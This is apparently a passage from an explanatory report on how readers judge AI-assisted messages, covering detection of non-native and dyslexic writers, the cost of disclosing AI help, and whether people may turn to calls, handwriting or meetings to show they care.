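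The explanation doesn't hold in every language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable than those by native speakers. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that most earlier studies compared different groups of writers, who may also have differed in topic and style. Detectors have also improved, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to the best current programs.

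Evidence on dyslexic writers is thinner. *LaMPost* (2022) tested an AI tool for writing emails with 19 dyslexic adults. Knowing that the tool used AI had no significant effect on what they thought of it or of their own writing. These users don't seem to have shared the stigma, but the study predates ChatGPT and did not examine the people who receive such emails.

Disclosing AI help can bring back the disadvantage that the help removed, though how much depends on the occasion. Disclosure lowered the rating of the health article's author by less than 3% of the scale, while the label on John's apology lowered his by 18%. A second-language writer would probably do better to disclose AI help with an article than to leave in mistakes that make readers doubt the content. In an apology to a friend, leaving the mistakes in may be safer. A dyslexic sender could explain why she needed the help, but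 only by disclosing her dyslexia.

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare three versions of the same message: one with the sender's mistakes, one corrected without a label, and one corrected with a label. Ideally, the reader would also know the sender, since a friend who is used to the sender's misspellings is unlikely to mind them.

### Calls, handwriting and meetings

The theory of mental proof predicts that if written messages stop proving that the sender cares, people who want to prove it may turn to phone calls, handwritten letters or meetings. YouGov and Omni Calculator asked people how they write and which messages they prefer, so their surveys don't show whether anyone has replaced a text with a call.

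When researchers last tested this, in experiments that the University of Michigan describes, readers didn't suspect unlabelled messages. If people switch from texting to calling because readers suspect AI wrote their texts, they have no reason to switch while readers still believe them. The switch should therefore start where suspicion is already high, perhaps between teachers and students.

Some alternatives are better proof than others. A handwritten letter shows that Maya spent time on it, but she could have copied the words from ChatGPT. A phone call is harder to fake, although 28% of Americans would already let AI handle their calls and messages. In a meeting, she has to answer Tom's questions herself, even if she rehearsed with a chatbot beforehand.

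Kadoma and colleagues consider a different future, in which using AI at work becomes as normal as using a spellchecker and people think less of those who don't. Both predictions could come true, with people using AI for work emails but meeting their friends in person.

Existing polls provide a baseline for measuring changes in how people write. In August 2025, most Americans still wrote text messages every day and 67% wrote emails at least weekly, so written messages remained common nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. YouGov also asked how often people wrote with pen or pencil on paper. Repeating that question would show whether handwriting is coming back, although the answers would include writing not meant for other people, such as shopping lists.
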